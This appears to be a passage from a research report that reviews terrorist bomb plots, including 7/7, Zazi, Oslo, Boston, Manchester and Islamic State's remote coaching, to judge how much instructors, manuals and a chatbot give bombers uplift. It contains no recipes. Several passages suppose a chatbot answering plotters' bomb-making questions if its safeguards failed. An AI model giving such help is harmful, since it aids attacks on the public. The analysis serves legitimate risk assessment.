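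Weak recruits are also a plausible explanation, because al-Qaeda did not choose these men for their aptitude. Rauf checked whether Khan and Tanweer were dedicated. The leaders in Waziristan valued Zazi and his friends because they could go home to New York, whatever their technical skill. Education is a poor guide to such skill. Shahzad had a business degree and had worked as a financial analyst, and his bomb failed. Khan's group included no engineer either. But Khan was a disciplined organiser, and the House of Commons report credits the group with good planning and security awareness. An instructor can encourage these qualities, but Khan may have had them before he met one.

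Police work explains Khan's success as much as Zazi's failure. MI5 came across Khan in early 2004, when he met Khyam while its officers were watching the Crevice group, but it did not pursue him. *Could 7/7 Have Been Prevented?* (2009), a review by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the British parliamentary body that oversees the intelligence agencies, explains that Khan was heard discussing fraud and going to fight in Pakistan, but not an attack on Britain. In 2004 MI5 could give reasonable coverage to only about 6 per cent of its known targets. Even among the targets it ranked as essential, which did not include Khan, 52 had no coverage at all. The committee found MI5's decision not to pursue him understandable.

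With more officers or a luckier lead, MI5 might have been listening when the calls from Rawalpindi began in 2005. Khan's habit of asking his handler for help could then have ended his plot, as the same habit ended Zazi's. His travel did not give him away either. British residents made nearly 400,000 visits to Pakistan in 2004, averaging 41 days, and the committee thought it unlikely that the agencies of the time would have detected that he had attended a camp.

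Frequent contact did not protect later plots either. After 7 July, Rauf took a larger part in a 2006 plot to blow up airliners flying from Heathrow. He helped to plan the attack, and in e-mails presented in court, he or someone close to him directed the men in Britain. American, British and Pakistani authorities stopped the plot that August, even though Rauf was a more experienced handler than a year earlier and gave his plotters more attention. The police were also far more alert after two attacks in London.

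Four plots are too few to separate these explanations, particularly since Khan had the advantage in training, previous experience and contact. Brandon finds that British plots without al-Qaeda's guidance were far more amateurish, and argues that many of the guided ones would never have become viable without it. His comparison plausibly supports the broader conclusion that training helps, but it cannot show which part of the training helped, because the groups that attended camps usually also had a handler to call afterwards.

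### Asking for help as a risk

The risk of asking for technical advice depends on who gives it. Khyam's advisers helped him little. On 20 February 2004 a man flew in from Canada to give him technical advice. MI5 watched the meeting and took the visit as confirmation that Khyam was actively planning an attack. His contacts added to a case that was already under way. MI5 had made him one of its top targets earlier that month because of other intelligence, and staff at a storage depot rang the police about a suspicious customer on the day the adviser arrived.

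Zazi's request seems to have mattered much more, because it gave the Americans their lead. The weak point was the courier, who was handling several cells and was already of interest to intelligence services. Shahzad and Khan also communicated with people abroad, but no one detected either of them that way before the attempt. Contact with an instructor therefore exposed only one of the four plots, though that single interception may have prevented several bombings on a crowded subway.

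A chatbot could take over this part of a trainer's work more easily than any other. Zazi sent written questions and wanted written answers, so an instructor in Pakistan could have helped him by e-mail without being in the room. A chatbot would have answered within seconds, unless its safeguards blocked the answer. It also would have had no links to other cells that could lead the police to him.

The men who had trained might get more from such answers than a novice would, because they had seen the task done properly. They could describe what had gone wrong and might recognise a false answer. The chatbot would complement the camp by keeping the training from a short course useful for longer. It would also substitute for the handler, who gave Khan technical advice for months after his training ended.

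Conversational AI would have replaced only part of the support these bombers received. Rauf knew what Khan had learned and who had taught him. He had judged Khan's commitment in person, and he helped to settle the targets. Some of his contribution may have been encouragement from someone the bombers trusted, which is hard to measure, and he had no reason to separate it from technical help in his own report. AI also would not have replaced the money that Shahzad's backers sent.

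The three unsuccessful plots also suggest that having a chatbot in place of a trainer would have mattered only in some cases. Only Zazi is known to have realised that he needed an answer he could not safely ask for. Ibrahim could have asked for help but did not. Shahzad could contact his instructors, but his bomb still failed. A chatbot would have helped Ibrahim or Shahzad only if he had realised that something was wrong and asked about it.

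The police could still lose valuable leads. When a plotter writes to a handler, the message can expose both of them and everyone else the handler is running, which is how a single courier came to connect cells in three countries. A question typed to a chatbot also creates a record, but the company that runs the system holds it. The police would learn of the question only if the company noticed and reported it, and even then the record would point to one man.

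## Bombers who had only manuals

The men who led the four plots from Pakistani camps had each spent at least a few days with an experienced instructor. Other plotters have had only texts and videos. In two early European attempts, in Germany in 2006 and Britain in 2007, none of the bombs exploded.

### Two students, a doctor and an engineer

On 31 July 2006 Youssef Mohamad El Hajdib and Jihad Hamad, two Lebanese men aged about twenty who had come to Germany to study, left suitcase bombs on two regional trains at Cologne's main station. Neither bomb went off. The men had built them from instructions they downloaded from the internet. Police published footage from the station's cameras and arrested El Hajdib, a student in Kiel, within three weeks. Hamad gave himself up in Lebanon a few days later. A Lebanese court sentenced him to twelve years in 2007. In 2008 a court in Düsseldorf sentenced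 El Hajdib to life, and the presiding judge said that Germany had probably never been closer to an Islamist attack. El Hajdib argued that he had only wanted to frighten people, much as the 21 July bombers in London had called their bombs a hoax.

The British plotters were older and much better educated. Bilal Abdulla was a British-born doctor who had qualified in Baghdad and worked at a hospital near Glasgow. Kafeel Ahmed was an Indian engineer studying for a doctorate in England. On 29 June 2007 they left two car bombs in central London, and both failed. The next day, with the police already looking for them, they drove a vehicle into the terminal at Glasgow Airport, where it burned but did not explode. Several bystanders were hurt. Ahmed died of his burns a month later. A jury convicted Abdulla in December 2008, and he must serve at least 32 years.

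Ahmed could certainly follow a technical text, and prosecutors said he had carried out experiments in India earlier that year. He and Abdulla also had money and a rented house to work in. Their failure suggests that neither schooling nor a little unsupervised practice makes up for a teacher, but they may also have had bad instructions or chosen a design that was too ambitious for beginners.

Both pairs may have learned from more than manuals. El Hajdib's brother Saddam was a senior member of Fatah al-Islam, a Lebanese jihadist group, and died fighting Lebanese security forces in 2007. Abdulla had spent part of 2006 in Iraq, and prosecutors said he had been in touch with insurgents there. Nobody has shown that these contacts taught the plotters anything about explosives, and any lessons they did give were of little help.

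### A library with few teachers

Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*, surveyed the training material that al-Qaeda's sympathisers were sharing online at the time, which someone like El Hajdib could have found. The best-known collection held about 300 Arabic documents by late 2004, some 10,000 pages in all, and its web page had recorded more than 390,000 visits by April 2007. Volunteers had compiled much of the shared material from published sources, often without the experience to judge whether it was right, so a beginner had to pick out the reliable parts.

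Videos were scarcer. By January 2007 Stenersen had found 27 that militants or their supporters had made at least partly themselves. Hezbollah had made 19 of the best 20, and al-Qaeda sympathisers had removed Hezbollah's name and passed them on. Stenersen judged that the videos left out essential steps, so an amateur could not have completed the most ambitious project from them alone, though someone with experience probably could. One forum user complained that another Hezbollah video "does not explain a thing, it is for those with advanced skills".

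Hezbollah may have meant its videos as teaching aids for an instructor. In May 2003 Israel intercepted a ship carrying 36 instructional discs. Israeli authorities said a Hezbollah explosives expert was also on board and was to be smuggled into Gaza with the discs. Other people later tried to use the videos without an instructor.

Advocates of home training also saw its limits. Abu Musab al-Suri, a jihadist strategist, argued in 2005 that training should move from foreign camps into every Muslim home, and he recommended internet manuals. But he wrote that people should make live explosives only under an experienced chemist's supervision. In 2004, al-Qaeda's Saudi branch published a fortnightly training magazine whose editors invited questions and set readers practical exercises for the summer. Stenersen found no other al-Qaeda affiliate that had tried so systematically to train people online,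 but she did not try to measure the results.

Web forums came closest to what a chatbot does, because readers could ask about what they had not understood. Stenersen analysed 764 threads from 2005 and 2006 in the training section of one large forum. Explosives and conventional weapons were by far the most popular subjects. Most of the self-appointed experts seemed to have little or no field experience, and their answers were basic. One exception was a man who taught in real training camps and also advised people online, which became known only after he was killed in Lebanon. Many of the people asking questions seemed to be curious teenagers. Active militants probably stayed away, since they knew intelligence services were reading the forums.

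A chatbot can draw on far more text than those volunteers could, and other users cannot read the conversation. It would therefore have been a better adviser than most people on the forum, but not better than the camp instructor, who could recall what pupils usually got wrong.

Stenersen concluded that the internet was more a "pre-school of jihad" than a university, since militants mostly treated online material as preparation for a real course. *How did Europe's Global Jihadis Obtain Training for their Militant Causes?*, a companion article by Nesser that she cites, compares how jihadists in Western Europe trained before and after the invasion of Afghanistan closed al-Qaeda's camps there. Nesser found that they still wanted real-life, military-style training, and that with "one possible exception" no cell had acquired its skills purely online. Both articles date from 2008, before the attacks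 in Oslo and Boston. Stenersen surveyed only public websites, so she did not cover private coaching by e-mail or chat.

### A plot that stalled

Failed attempts seldom leave enough evidence to show where the plotters got stuck. In *A critical analysis of the role of the internet in the preparation* (2015), Holbrook examines one that did. He used four prosecution documents from the case of two unnamed people in Britain who had planned to attack Jewish targets. One pleaded guilty and a jury convicted the other.

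The pair watched synagogues and community centres for about four months. They began experimenting roughly three weeks before their arrest, and their first attempts appear to have failed. They then went back online, downloaded a huge collection of manuals in one go and typed elementary questions into a search engine. Police found residue from the experiments that was more than three weeks old, although the two were still reading and trying things out. Holbrook infers that the work was going badly. They also did not follow the security advice they had downloaded. One used an online name that advertised his sympathies, and their satellite navigation system had stored their scouting trips.

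Prosecutors have reason to stress how dangerous a defendant is, so their documents probably do not exaggerate the pair's difficulties. But the arrest ended the attempt early, and Holbrook allows that the two might eventually have succeeded. He also warns against generalising from a single case. The police found the pair by accident when they came to the address about something unrelated. Without that visit, the two might have given up and nobody would have known they had tried.

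These two knew they were stuck and were asking questions, so they would probably have gained more from a chatbot than Ibrahim or Shahzad, who apparently did not realise that anything was wrong. They also had far more text than they could digest. Unless its safeguards stopped it, a chatbot could have answered their elementary questions and summarised much of the reading. They would still have had to do the practical work themselves, and Holbrook thinks they lacked resolve as well as knowledge.

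### Reading a manual and benefiting from it

Researchers disagree about how much online instructions matter, and Conway, Parker and Looney's *Online Jihadi Instructional Content* sets out both positions. Sceptics, including Kenney, argue that bomb-making takes hands-on practice and that many online recipes are wrong. Others point to attackers who used such guides.

Both can be right, since a guide can help someone who could not have succeeded with it alone. The disagreement matters more when it is about uplift, and the most specific evidence on that comes from MI5. Conway and colleagues quote its 2014 statement about *Inspire*, an English-language magazine that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched in 2010. MI5 said that people involved in at least seven of the ten attacks planned in Britain since the magazine's launch had read it, and that it had "significantly enhanced the capability" of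 individuals in four of the ten.

The second figure is more useful, because almost anyone drawn to al-Qaeda in those years might have read its best-known magazine. It implies that, as far as MI5 could tell, the magazine made no significant difference to capability in most of the plots. But MI5 did not publicly explain how it judged improvements in capability, or what the plotters could have done with other material. A more capable plotter may also still fail to build a working bomb.

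Conway and colleagues examined 26 issues of three jihadist magazines and found 43 practical guides, 34 of them in *Inspire*. Bomb-making was the most common subject, with 13 guides, and those guides also had the most pictures. In *Inspire* they averaged about 32 each, compared with ten for guides to shooting. The magazines' writers addressed beginners and played down the difficulty. Conway and colleagues reason that so many pictures must make success more likely. That is plausible, but they studied only the magazines and did not test the claim on readers. A guide that makes a hard task look easy could also lead beginners to skip the practice they need.

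A failed bomb could still serve the magazine's propaganda. Holbrook notes that its writers presented Faisal Shahzad as a success, although his bomb failed in Times Square, because he had attracted publicity and put politicians under pressure.

### Oslo and Boston

Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian far-right extremist, is the clearest case of someone building a large bomb without a teacher. On 22 July 2011 he bombed the government quarter in Oslo, killing eight people, and then killed 69 more, most of them teenagers, in a shooting at a political youth camp on the island of Utøya. Police found no accomplice or instructor. Breivik did not finish school and had far less formal education than Ahmed or Abdulla.

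He had much more time than most plotters. He had been preparing for years, and at the start of May 2011 he moved to a remote rented farm, where he worked full-time for about eleven weeks. He lived on credit cards and savings from a business that sold fake diplomas. He had no job and lived alone, so a mistake usually delayed him by days instead of ending the plot. His diary records repeated setbacks, and like the Provisional IRA's engineers he learned by trial and error, though alone.

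Isolation also reduced the chance that anyone would report him. Still, the Norwegian government's commission on the attacks concluded that the security service could have become aware of him beforehand if it had worked better. It found no grounds for saying that the service could and should have prevented the attacks.

Breivik's case shows that a bomber does not strictly need a trainer. It also suggests how a chatbot could help even someone who would succeed without one. If good answers had cut his eleven weeks to six, neighbours and officials would have had less time to notice him, and he would have had less time to lose heart. It is hard to say how much time they would have saved, since much of his work was physical labour. Most of his victims died by shooting, for which he had trained at a gun club.

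The Boston case is less clear. On 15 April 2013 Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a former amateur boxer who had dropped out of community college, and his brother Dzhokhar, a university student, set off two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. Conway and colleagues report that most analysts think the bombs were based on instructions in *Inspire*, and prosecutors at Dzhokhar's trial in 2015 showed that the brothers had owned copies. *Inspire*'s writers claimed the attack as their own success, but they had an obvious interest in doing so.

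But prosecutors had earlier argued, in a May 2014 court filing, that the brothers would have found the bombs difficult to make without training or help from someone else. Tamerlan had spent about six months in Russia in 2012, mainly in Dagestan, where an Islamist insurgency was under way. Investigators never established that he trained there, and they identified no one who helped the brothers at home.

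If the Tsarnaevs did learn from the magazine alone, it is unclear why they succeeded where the German students failed. Their aim was simpler than that of Abdulla and Ahmed, who tried to build car bombs, but the students' aim was modest too. Breivik had privacy, money and patience, but Abdulla and Ahmed had a rented house and enough money. None of these advantages was present in both successes and absent from both failures. The instructions may also have improved. The German students used what they could find in 2006, whereas the Tsarnaevs had an illustrated guide in English written for novices. If clearer explanation made that much difference, chatbots could make an even bigger one, because they can rephrase a step until the reader understands it. It therefore matters a great deal whether the Tsarnaevs had help, but nobody outside the plot seems to know.

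### What the Manchester inquiry found

On 22 May 2017 Salman Abedi, a 22-year-old from Manchester whose parents were Libyan, blew himself up at the end of a concert at the Manchester Arena and killed 22 people. Explanations of how he had learned to make the bomb changed several times. Two days later the city's police chief said his officers were investigating a network, and the interior minister said Abedi had recently returned from Libya (Reuters, in Fortune, 2017). Within weeks newspapers were describing him as self-taught. The Independent repeated a report in The Times, which cited a source with knowledge of the investigation, that Abedi had learned from YouTube tutorials.

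The public inquiry followed a police investigation that had seized more than 900 digital devices and taken over 4,000 witness statements. In *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3* (Saunders, 2023), its chairman, a retired judge, found it likely that Abedi and his brother Hashem had watched an instructional video that Islamic State published in November 2016, or one very like it. But he thought the video was "not capable of being a complete explanation" for what they knew.

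Saunders concluded that Salman Abedi had probably received instruction in Libya in 2016 and had likely received practical instruction there again between 15 April and 18 May 2017. He could not rule out that someone had taught Abedi in Britain, either as well as or instead of in Libya in 2016. There was no direct evidence of where or when the teaching took place. Saunders could not say who gave it or in what circumstances, and its length is unknown.

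There is no direct evidence that the brothers watched the video either. The police recovered only two of the fourteen electronic devices the brothers had used, and neither provided any. Saunders relied on the video's timing and on how closely the bomb resembled the one in it.

Three pieces of evidence persuaded Saunders that Abedi had also had a teacher. Abedi had stayed in Libya before the plot began and again just before the attack. After the second trip, he replaced some of what he had gathered, to make the bomb deadlier. Saunders also thought that Abedi, who had done poorly in education, could not have managed such complex work from a video or written instructions without practising beforehand. Abedi did the final work alone in a rented flat in Manchester between 18 and 22 May, while Hashem was still in Libya. In 2020 a jury convicted Hashem of the 22 murders, and he later admitted to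 the inquiry's lawyers that he had taken a full part.

The evidence about the trips does not depend on any theory of learning, but the argument from complexity rests on the assumption that a poorly educated man could not learn this from instructions alone. Citing Manchester as proof that bombers need teachers is therefore partly circular. Breivik's record also makes it risky to infer much from a poor education, though the inference is stronger for Abedi, who had only a few days to complete the work, than for Breivik, who had months to correct his mistakes.

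Saunders thought the brothers had probably also taken advice on avoiding detection, most likely in Libya. The video did not cover that subject, and he doubted that internet research could account for everything they did. MI5 had assessed, on the intelligence available at the time, that only the brothers had knowingly taken part, but Saunders found it more likely than not that other people had been knowingly involved in plotting a bomb, even if they did not know all the details.

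### Why these cases give no success rate

A researcher relying on newspapers from June 2017 would have classified the Manchester bombing as a success for manual-only learning, but the inquiry's report points to a probable case of training. The classification of the London bombings of 7 July 2005 changed in much the same way. Loose labels also make cases harder to classify. VOX-Pol (2015), a European research network, found that news reports from a single month used "online radicalisation" for everything from reading about foreign events to posting an attack plan on a blog.

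Investigators' assumptions can also make manuals look less effective than they are. Investigators who believe that nobody can build a working bomb from a manual will suspect a hidden teacher whenever a bomb works, as may have happened in Boston. They have less reason to look for one when a bomb fails.

The table sets out what is known about possible teachers in the main cases.

| Plot | Plotters | Possible teacher | Outcome |
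|---|---|---|---|
| German trains, 2006 | Two students | One plotter's brother was in a jihadist group, but no teaching shown | Bombs failed |
| London and Glasgow, 2007 | A doctor and an engineer | Alleged insurgent contacts in Iraq, but no teaching shown | Bombs failed, one attacker died |
| Holbrook's British case | Two people, unnamed | None described | Stalled, then arrested |
| Oslo, 2011 | One man who had left school early | None found | Bomb killed 8 |
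| Boston, 2013 | A college dropout and a student | Prosecutors once suspected help, but nobody identified | 3 killed |
| Manchester, 2017 | Two brothers, one of whom carried out the attack | Probable instruction in Libya, teacher unknown | 22 killed |

Oslo is the only deadly bombing in the table for which nobody has seriously suggested that the bomber had a teacher. The table leaves out everyone who gave up unnoticed, so it does not show that manuals work once in six attempts.

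No published count appears to compare bombers who had a teacher with bombers who had only manuals. The closest is a 2013 study by Thomas Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, in the *American Political Science Review*. He compiled a dataset of jihadist plots in Western countries from 1990 to 2010 and compared those that included a veteran of a foreign conflict with those that did not. Plots with a veteran were about one and a half times as likely to reach the point of attack and about twice as likely to kill.

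That is evidence that experience helps, and it comes from many more plots than the six above. But it does not isolate the effect of teaching, because a veteran may never have studied explosives and may also be more committed or better connected than other plotters. The comparison also cannot show how the plots without veterans would have fared if the plotters had had someone to ask. Jihadists have tried to offer such help from a distance, including through online courses. Stenersen found in *'Bomb-making for Beginners'* that these courses had few active participants but attracted wide interest.

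## Human teachers at a distance: an online course and Islamic State's remote coaches

Online courses, and later private messages between an operative and a recruit, were more like a chatbot than ordinary forum threads were, because someone had taken on the job of answering the learner's questions. But only a small number of people ever did this job.

### A month-long course on a forum

On 20 April 2011 a user calling himself Adnan Shukri opened a thread on Shumukh al-Islam, a well-known jihadist forum, and offered an explosives course for beginners. Stenersen, who studied the thread, could not identify him. Shukri said he was passing on lessons from Abdullah Dhu al-Bajadin, a pseudonym that one or more self-proclaimed explosives experts had used since at least 2006. He posted illustrated notes and video clips, set homework, and answered questions in the thread and by private message. The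 first part of the course had eight lessons and ended with an exam.

By 11 November the thread had 19,198 views, more than any other in the forum's section on explosives. Only 58 members had posted in it, and nine had posted more than ten times. Six handed in the exam. Stenersen estimates that the course had ten or twenty active students at most. The views count page loads, so nobody knows how many people read the thread without posting, and some of them were presumably researchers or intelligence officers.

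Stenersen doesn't sort the 300 or so replies by subject. But Shukri titled the thread with a beginner's question about where to start, and Stenersen thinks this is the hurdle that such courses remove. Breivik, who claimed to have spent 200 hours in two weeks finding and studying instructions, did not need a course, but one would have helped someone less patient who wanted to be told what to read first.

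The course's dependence on two men kept it from growing. On 5 May Shukri announced that Dhu al-Bajadin had lost his internet connection. Shukri taught alone from the next day, then vanished on 21 May, two lessons into the second part. Members kept posting until November without a teacher. Stenersen considers this reliance on one or very few instructors the main weakness of such courses. Al-Qaeda's leaders could perhaps have found replacements, but she sees no sign that they were making a determined effort to train people online.

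Al-Qaeda had taught at a distance before. According to Fadil Harun, a senior member, it offered some courses for future leaders by letter in 1999 and 2000. These covered only theory, and the same people learned practical skills in camps and at the Taliban's front lines.

A chatbot would not have vanished after a month, but it might not have made the students more persistent. Only about one in ten of those who posted took the exam, even though it required just written answers. Nobody knows whether any of the six ever built anything.

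Stenersen also describes three men in Ohio who sought a human trainer although they had access to online courses. In 2004 and 2005 they were looking for training to fight American forces in Iraq. They had downloaded manuals and videos, and one of them, Marwan El Hindi, knew of a forum that offered a basic and an advanced course. They turned to Darren Griffin, a former special forces soldier who was working undercover for the FBI, and El Hindi helped him register for the basic course. Stenersen infers that the men couldn't absorb the material alone. That is likely, though Griffin also had good reason to make himself useful. A jury convicted all three men in 2008.

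In a later paper, *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms*, she distinguishes self-study from learning through contact with other jihadists online. Self-study is more common and has become easier because the material is better designed for teaching. She considers online contact potentially powerful but says jihadists have not fully exploited it. Open training sessions had become rarer, and she thought they had probably moved to encrypted apps, where researchers know little about them.

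### Why Islamic State turned to private messages

Most of what is known about encrypted teaching concerns Islamic State, the jihadist group that held much of Syria and Iraq from 2014. HSToday, an American homeland security news site, counts a plot as "virtually planned" only if the perpetrators had no physical ties to the group, such as earlier training with it. That definition excludes Mohammed Siddique Khan and Najibullah Zazi, who had met their instructors before writing to them, whereas the remote coaches' recruits had usually met no one from the group.

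Cragin and Weil (2018), in *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations*, argue that the group came to rely on coaching because it was running out of better options. Military pressure and tighter controls on the Turkish border had made it harder to send trained fighters home. The same controls stopped recruits from reaching Syria, and several coached plotters had first asked how to get there. Aaron Daniels, from Ohio, was still trying to join the group abroad in November 2016, when police arrested him on his way to Libya.

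Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman (2017) explain in *ISIL's Virtual Planners* that Islamic State assigned its coaches to countries by nationality and language so that they could use old contacts at home. Neil Prakash, an Australian, coached Australians, and both he and a cell he was guiding in 2015 had links to the same Islamic centre in Melbourne.

Like the forum course, remote coaching depended on a few people. American and British forces tracked the coaches and killed several in 2015 and 2016, among them Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker who had guided plotters in the United States, Britain and Australia. Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning*, counts 57 coached plots between 2014 and 2020 and finds a sharp drop after 2016. He attributes this to the coaches' deaths and Islamic State's loss of territory.

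### The Hyderabad cell

One of the most closely documented cases is from India. *Not 'lone wolves' after all*, the Anchorage Daily News' version of a 2017 New York Times article, describes how operatives guided a cell in Hyderabad for 17 months. The Times had obtained interrogation records of three of the eight suspects. The cell's leader, Mohammed Ibrahim Yazdani, was a 30-year-old engineer who had worked as a quality inspector in Saudi Arabia. He wanted to move his family to Syria, so he found a recruiter on Twitter.

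The technical teaching took up very little of the 17 months. For more than a year, while Yazdani tried and failed to get visas for Greece and Turkey, he was encouraged by the recruiter, a Sudanese man known as Abu Issa al-Amriki. Al-Amriki then told him to work for the group in India. In April 2016, just after passing Yazdani to another handler, who spoke fluent Hindi, al-Amriki died in an airstrike. The first weapons reached the cell at the end of May, and police arrested the men on 29 June.

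The second handler did more organising than teaching. He vetted the friends and relatives Yazdani recruited and arranged at least four deliveries to hidden pick-up points, including pistols, ammunition and materials for explosives. The pistols were rusty, so he told the men to travel about 600 miles and leave about $1,000 as payment for other weapons. For the bomb he sent an instructional video. The men tried several times to follow it and failed, although the group's operatives were in near-constant touch with them until moments before the arrests. Police listened as the men discussed their difficulties by phone in a crude code.

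It is unclear whether they asked the handler for help with the step they failed at, or whether he could have given it, since someone who can arrange a delivery may not know how to make a bomb. A chatbot might have explained the step better, but its help would also have been remote.

The account depends heavily on what the suspects told police, and Indian courts do not normally accept confessions to police officers as evidence. The families deny the plot and accuse the authorities of planting evidence. The newspaper did find the cell's pledge of allegiance online, where Yazdani had said it would be. The men could not identify either handler, which is a common difficulty. Telangana Today (2026) reports that India's National Investigation Agency is still trying to trace the online handler in another case, which it took over in January 2020.

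Other recruits did build devices on advice alone. ThePrint's *ISIS terrorist sentenced to 7-year imprisonment in Parbhani ISIL case* describes a cell in western India that made a device on directions from Syria. In Melbourne in 2015 a teenager made bombs under Hussain's instruction. Police intervened before anyone used these devices, so it is hard to say how good the teaching was.

### A bomb by courier

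In 2017 operatives in Syria tried a different method and had most of a bomb sent to Australia. Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat were Lebanese-born brothers who did manual work in Sydney. In January their brother Tarek, who was with Islamic State in its Syrian capital, Raqqa, contacted them. He later put Khaled in touch with a man whom Australian court records call only "the Controller". The Danish broadcaster DR has identified him as Basil Hassan, a Danish engineering graduate. In April someone in Turkey sent the brothers the part-built device by international courier.

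Khaled finished the bomb over the next three months. He sent photographs of his progress, and Hassan or Tarek told him what to do next. On 15 July the brothers took the bomb to Sydney airport in the hand luggage of a fourth brother, Amer, who knew nothing about it. He was flying to Abu Dhabi on a plane with some 400 other people. Airline staff told Amer that his bags were too heavy. Khaled took the bomb out, and Amer flew without it.

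The coaches also gave Khaled two jobs to do from scratch. Hassan sent him a video about making an explosive, which Khaled tried but decided was too difficult and dangerous. He then attempted the first stage of a poison-gas weapon, sent Hassan photographs and mentioned a result that puzzled him. Police arrested the brothers about an hour later, and forensic tests showed that he had done it incorrectly. A judge sentenced Khaled to 40 years in prison and Mahmoud to 36.

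The same pupil, with the same coaches, therefore got furthest on the task where somebody else had already done the skilled work. The comparison is rough, since the three tasks were not equally hard and the arrests cut the last one short. But the decision to post the device also suggests that Hassan doubted instructions would be enough for these two men, whom his adviser Tarek had known all their lives. He would otherwise have had little reason to risk the parcel being intercepted, which would have exposed the plot and perhaps the people in Turkey who sent it.

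Advice still mattered, because Khaled had no known training in explosives and police concluded that the finished bomb would have worked. The brothers had dismantled it by the time of the arrests, and airport security detected a police-built replica in every test. The case shows that coaching by photograph can guide a beginner through the last part of a job. A chatbot that interprets images could in principle do some of the same checking.

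Hassan depended on Khaled to tell him what was happening, whereas an instructor on the spot would have known. After the failure at the airport, Khaled claimed that Amer had returned the luggage on his own initiative. The judge thought that Khaled, to protect himself, had removed the bomb and then lied about it.

Sending devices also requires a trustworthy recipient. Most coaches recruited strangers, and in 2018 one based in Syria reportedly sent two bombs to a supposed supporter in Lebanon who was an intelligence agent. The Sydney method did not spread, partly because Islamic State lost Raqqa three months after the arrests.

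### Knowledge, money and encouragement

In the American cases the coaches taught even less. *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017) uses court files and interviews to examine contacts between the group's operatives and 19 people in the United States. It divides the operatives' work into direct plotting and "encouragement and facilitation", and finds that the second was more common.

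Even direct plotting involved little technical instruction. Hussain gave Munir Abdulkader, a young man in Ohio, the name and address of a soldier to kidnap and kill. The two discussed weapons, and Hussain encouraged him after his first visit to a shooting range, but Abdulkader learned to shoot at the range. Another plotter consulted Hussain as a religious authority, asking whether a friend could rightly kill himself in an attack on police, and Hussain said yes.

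Emanuel Lutchman, a 25-year-old in Rochester, New York, asked al-Amriki about travelling to join the group. Al-Amriki told him to prove himself first with an attack on New Year's Eve, and promised to vouch for him afterwards. When Lutchman had doubts, al-Amriki listened patiently and reassured him. The FBI arrested Lutchman five days after the two first made contact.

The table separates teaching from the other help that coaches gave in the better-documented cases.

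| Plot | Reported practical teaching | Other help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church near Paris, 2015 | Little beyond logistics | Guns and a car | Church attack failed, but the plotter killed a woman |
| Rochester, 2015 | Advice on planning and avoiding arrest | Encouragement, promise to vouch for him | Arrested |
| Virginia, 2016 | None | $700 and an introduction to an accomplice | Arrested, as the accomplice was an FBI informant |
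| Hyderabad, 2016 | Instructional video, secure communication | Weapons, materials, vetting of members | Arrested with bomb unfinished |
| Church in Normandy, 2016 | None | Introduced the two attackers to each other | Priest killed |
| Sydney, 2017 | Close guidance by messages and photographs | Part-built device | Bomb never boarded, brothers arrested |

The two plots in the table that killed someone needed hardly any instruction. In Normandy, the contribution of the coach, a French operative named Rachid Kassim, was to introduce two strangers, who met only days before they cut the priest's throat. Kassim also connected several women who then tried and failed to blow up a car near Notre-Dame in Paris.

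Encouragement, unlike an introduction or money, consists only of words. It may have been the coaches' most important contribution, since al-Amriki and Hussain persuaded men who wanted to emigrate to plan attacks at home instead. Its force came partly from who the coaches were. Lutchman wanted approval from a member of the organisation he hoped to join, and a machine's approval would not have got him into Libya.

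A coach's advice could also be sound but impossible for the attacker to follow. In Germany in 2016, a coach told a teenager who was about to attack train passengers with an axe that a car would do more harm. The teenager replied that he had no driving licence.

### Counting successes

Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens call Islamic State's remote coaching a "game changer". Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman call it a critical innovation and argue that it can provide "the same services once provided by physical networks". They note that Anwar al-Awlaki, al-Qaeda's best-known English-language preacher, mostly broadcast a call to violence and hoped that someone would act on it, whereas Islamic State's coaches could answer doubts as they arose. Indian officials believed that one coach was in touch with more than 800 people.

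The political scientist John Mueller reached the opposite conclusion in October 2017. He argued that coaches had little control over recruits, who were often naive, careless or troubled, and that much of their advice was poor. Police could also join the conversation, because coach and recruit usually had to find each other in public before switching to encrypted messages. In five of the seven American plots that Mueller examined, an FBI informant or undercover agent was in contact with the plotter. The seven plots killed nobody except some of the attackers. He thought the Normandy murder was the only killing in Europe in which coaching had clearly played a substantial part.

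The two sides measure different things. Mueller asks whether a coach's practical help led to deaths. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens count plots that involved contact with a coach, and find at least eight among 38 American plots inspired by Islamic State between March 2014 and March 2017. For Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, coaching succeeds if it gives the group, with few resources, attacks it can claim and publicise, even if they kill few people. They concede that the lack of in-person training is a disadvantage.

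Counts of online instruction can differ for the same set of cases. Petter Nesser, Anne Stenersen and Emilie Oftedal listed 38 plots in Europe with some link to Islamic State between 2014 and autumn 2016, and found online instruction in 19. Three of these involved people who had already fought abroad, and leaving them out gives 16, the figure Dass uses. Mueller found only about 13 in their appendix, some of which they had marked as possible.

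The amount of contact between an attacker and a remote coach is also a poor measure of how much the coach taught. In May 2015, two gunmen attacked an exhibition of Muhammad cartoons in Garland, Texas, and police shot both dead before they got inside. That morning, one of them had exchanged 109 encrypted messages with someone overseas. The FBI said it could not read the messages, so they might have contained tactical advice or only prayers.

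Mueller's standard is more relevant to whether coaches can replace trainers, but his tally is slightly too low. He mentions that Sid Ahmed Ghlam, the plotter in the 2015 church case near Paris, shot himself in the leg, but omits Aurélie Châtelain, whom Ghlam killed that day. A French court convicted him of her murder in 2020. Mueller's tally also predates some of what is now known about the April 2017 truck attack in Stockholm, which killed five people. Dass says two coaches guided the driver by messaging app.

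Later figures broadly support Mueller. Dass found that 89 per cent of the 57 plots he studied failed, which leaves about six successes, most of which relied on simple methods such as knives and vehicles. A high failure rate alone is weak evidence about coaching, because many uncoached plots fail too. But Cragin and Weil found that coached plots were less likely to kill than plots by fighters whom the group had trained and sent, and also less likely to kill than plots by people who acted on their own.

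That last result does not show that coaching made plotters worse. Coaches may have attracted less capable people, or pushed them into harder attacks than they would have chosen. Contact with a coach also gave police a way to find the plotters. Solitary plotters' failure rate also looks lower than it is, because most of their abandoned attempts go unrecorded.

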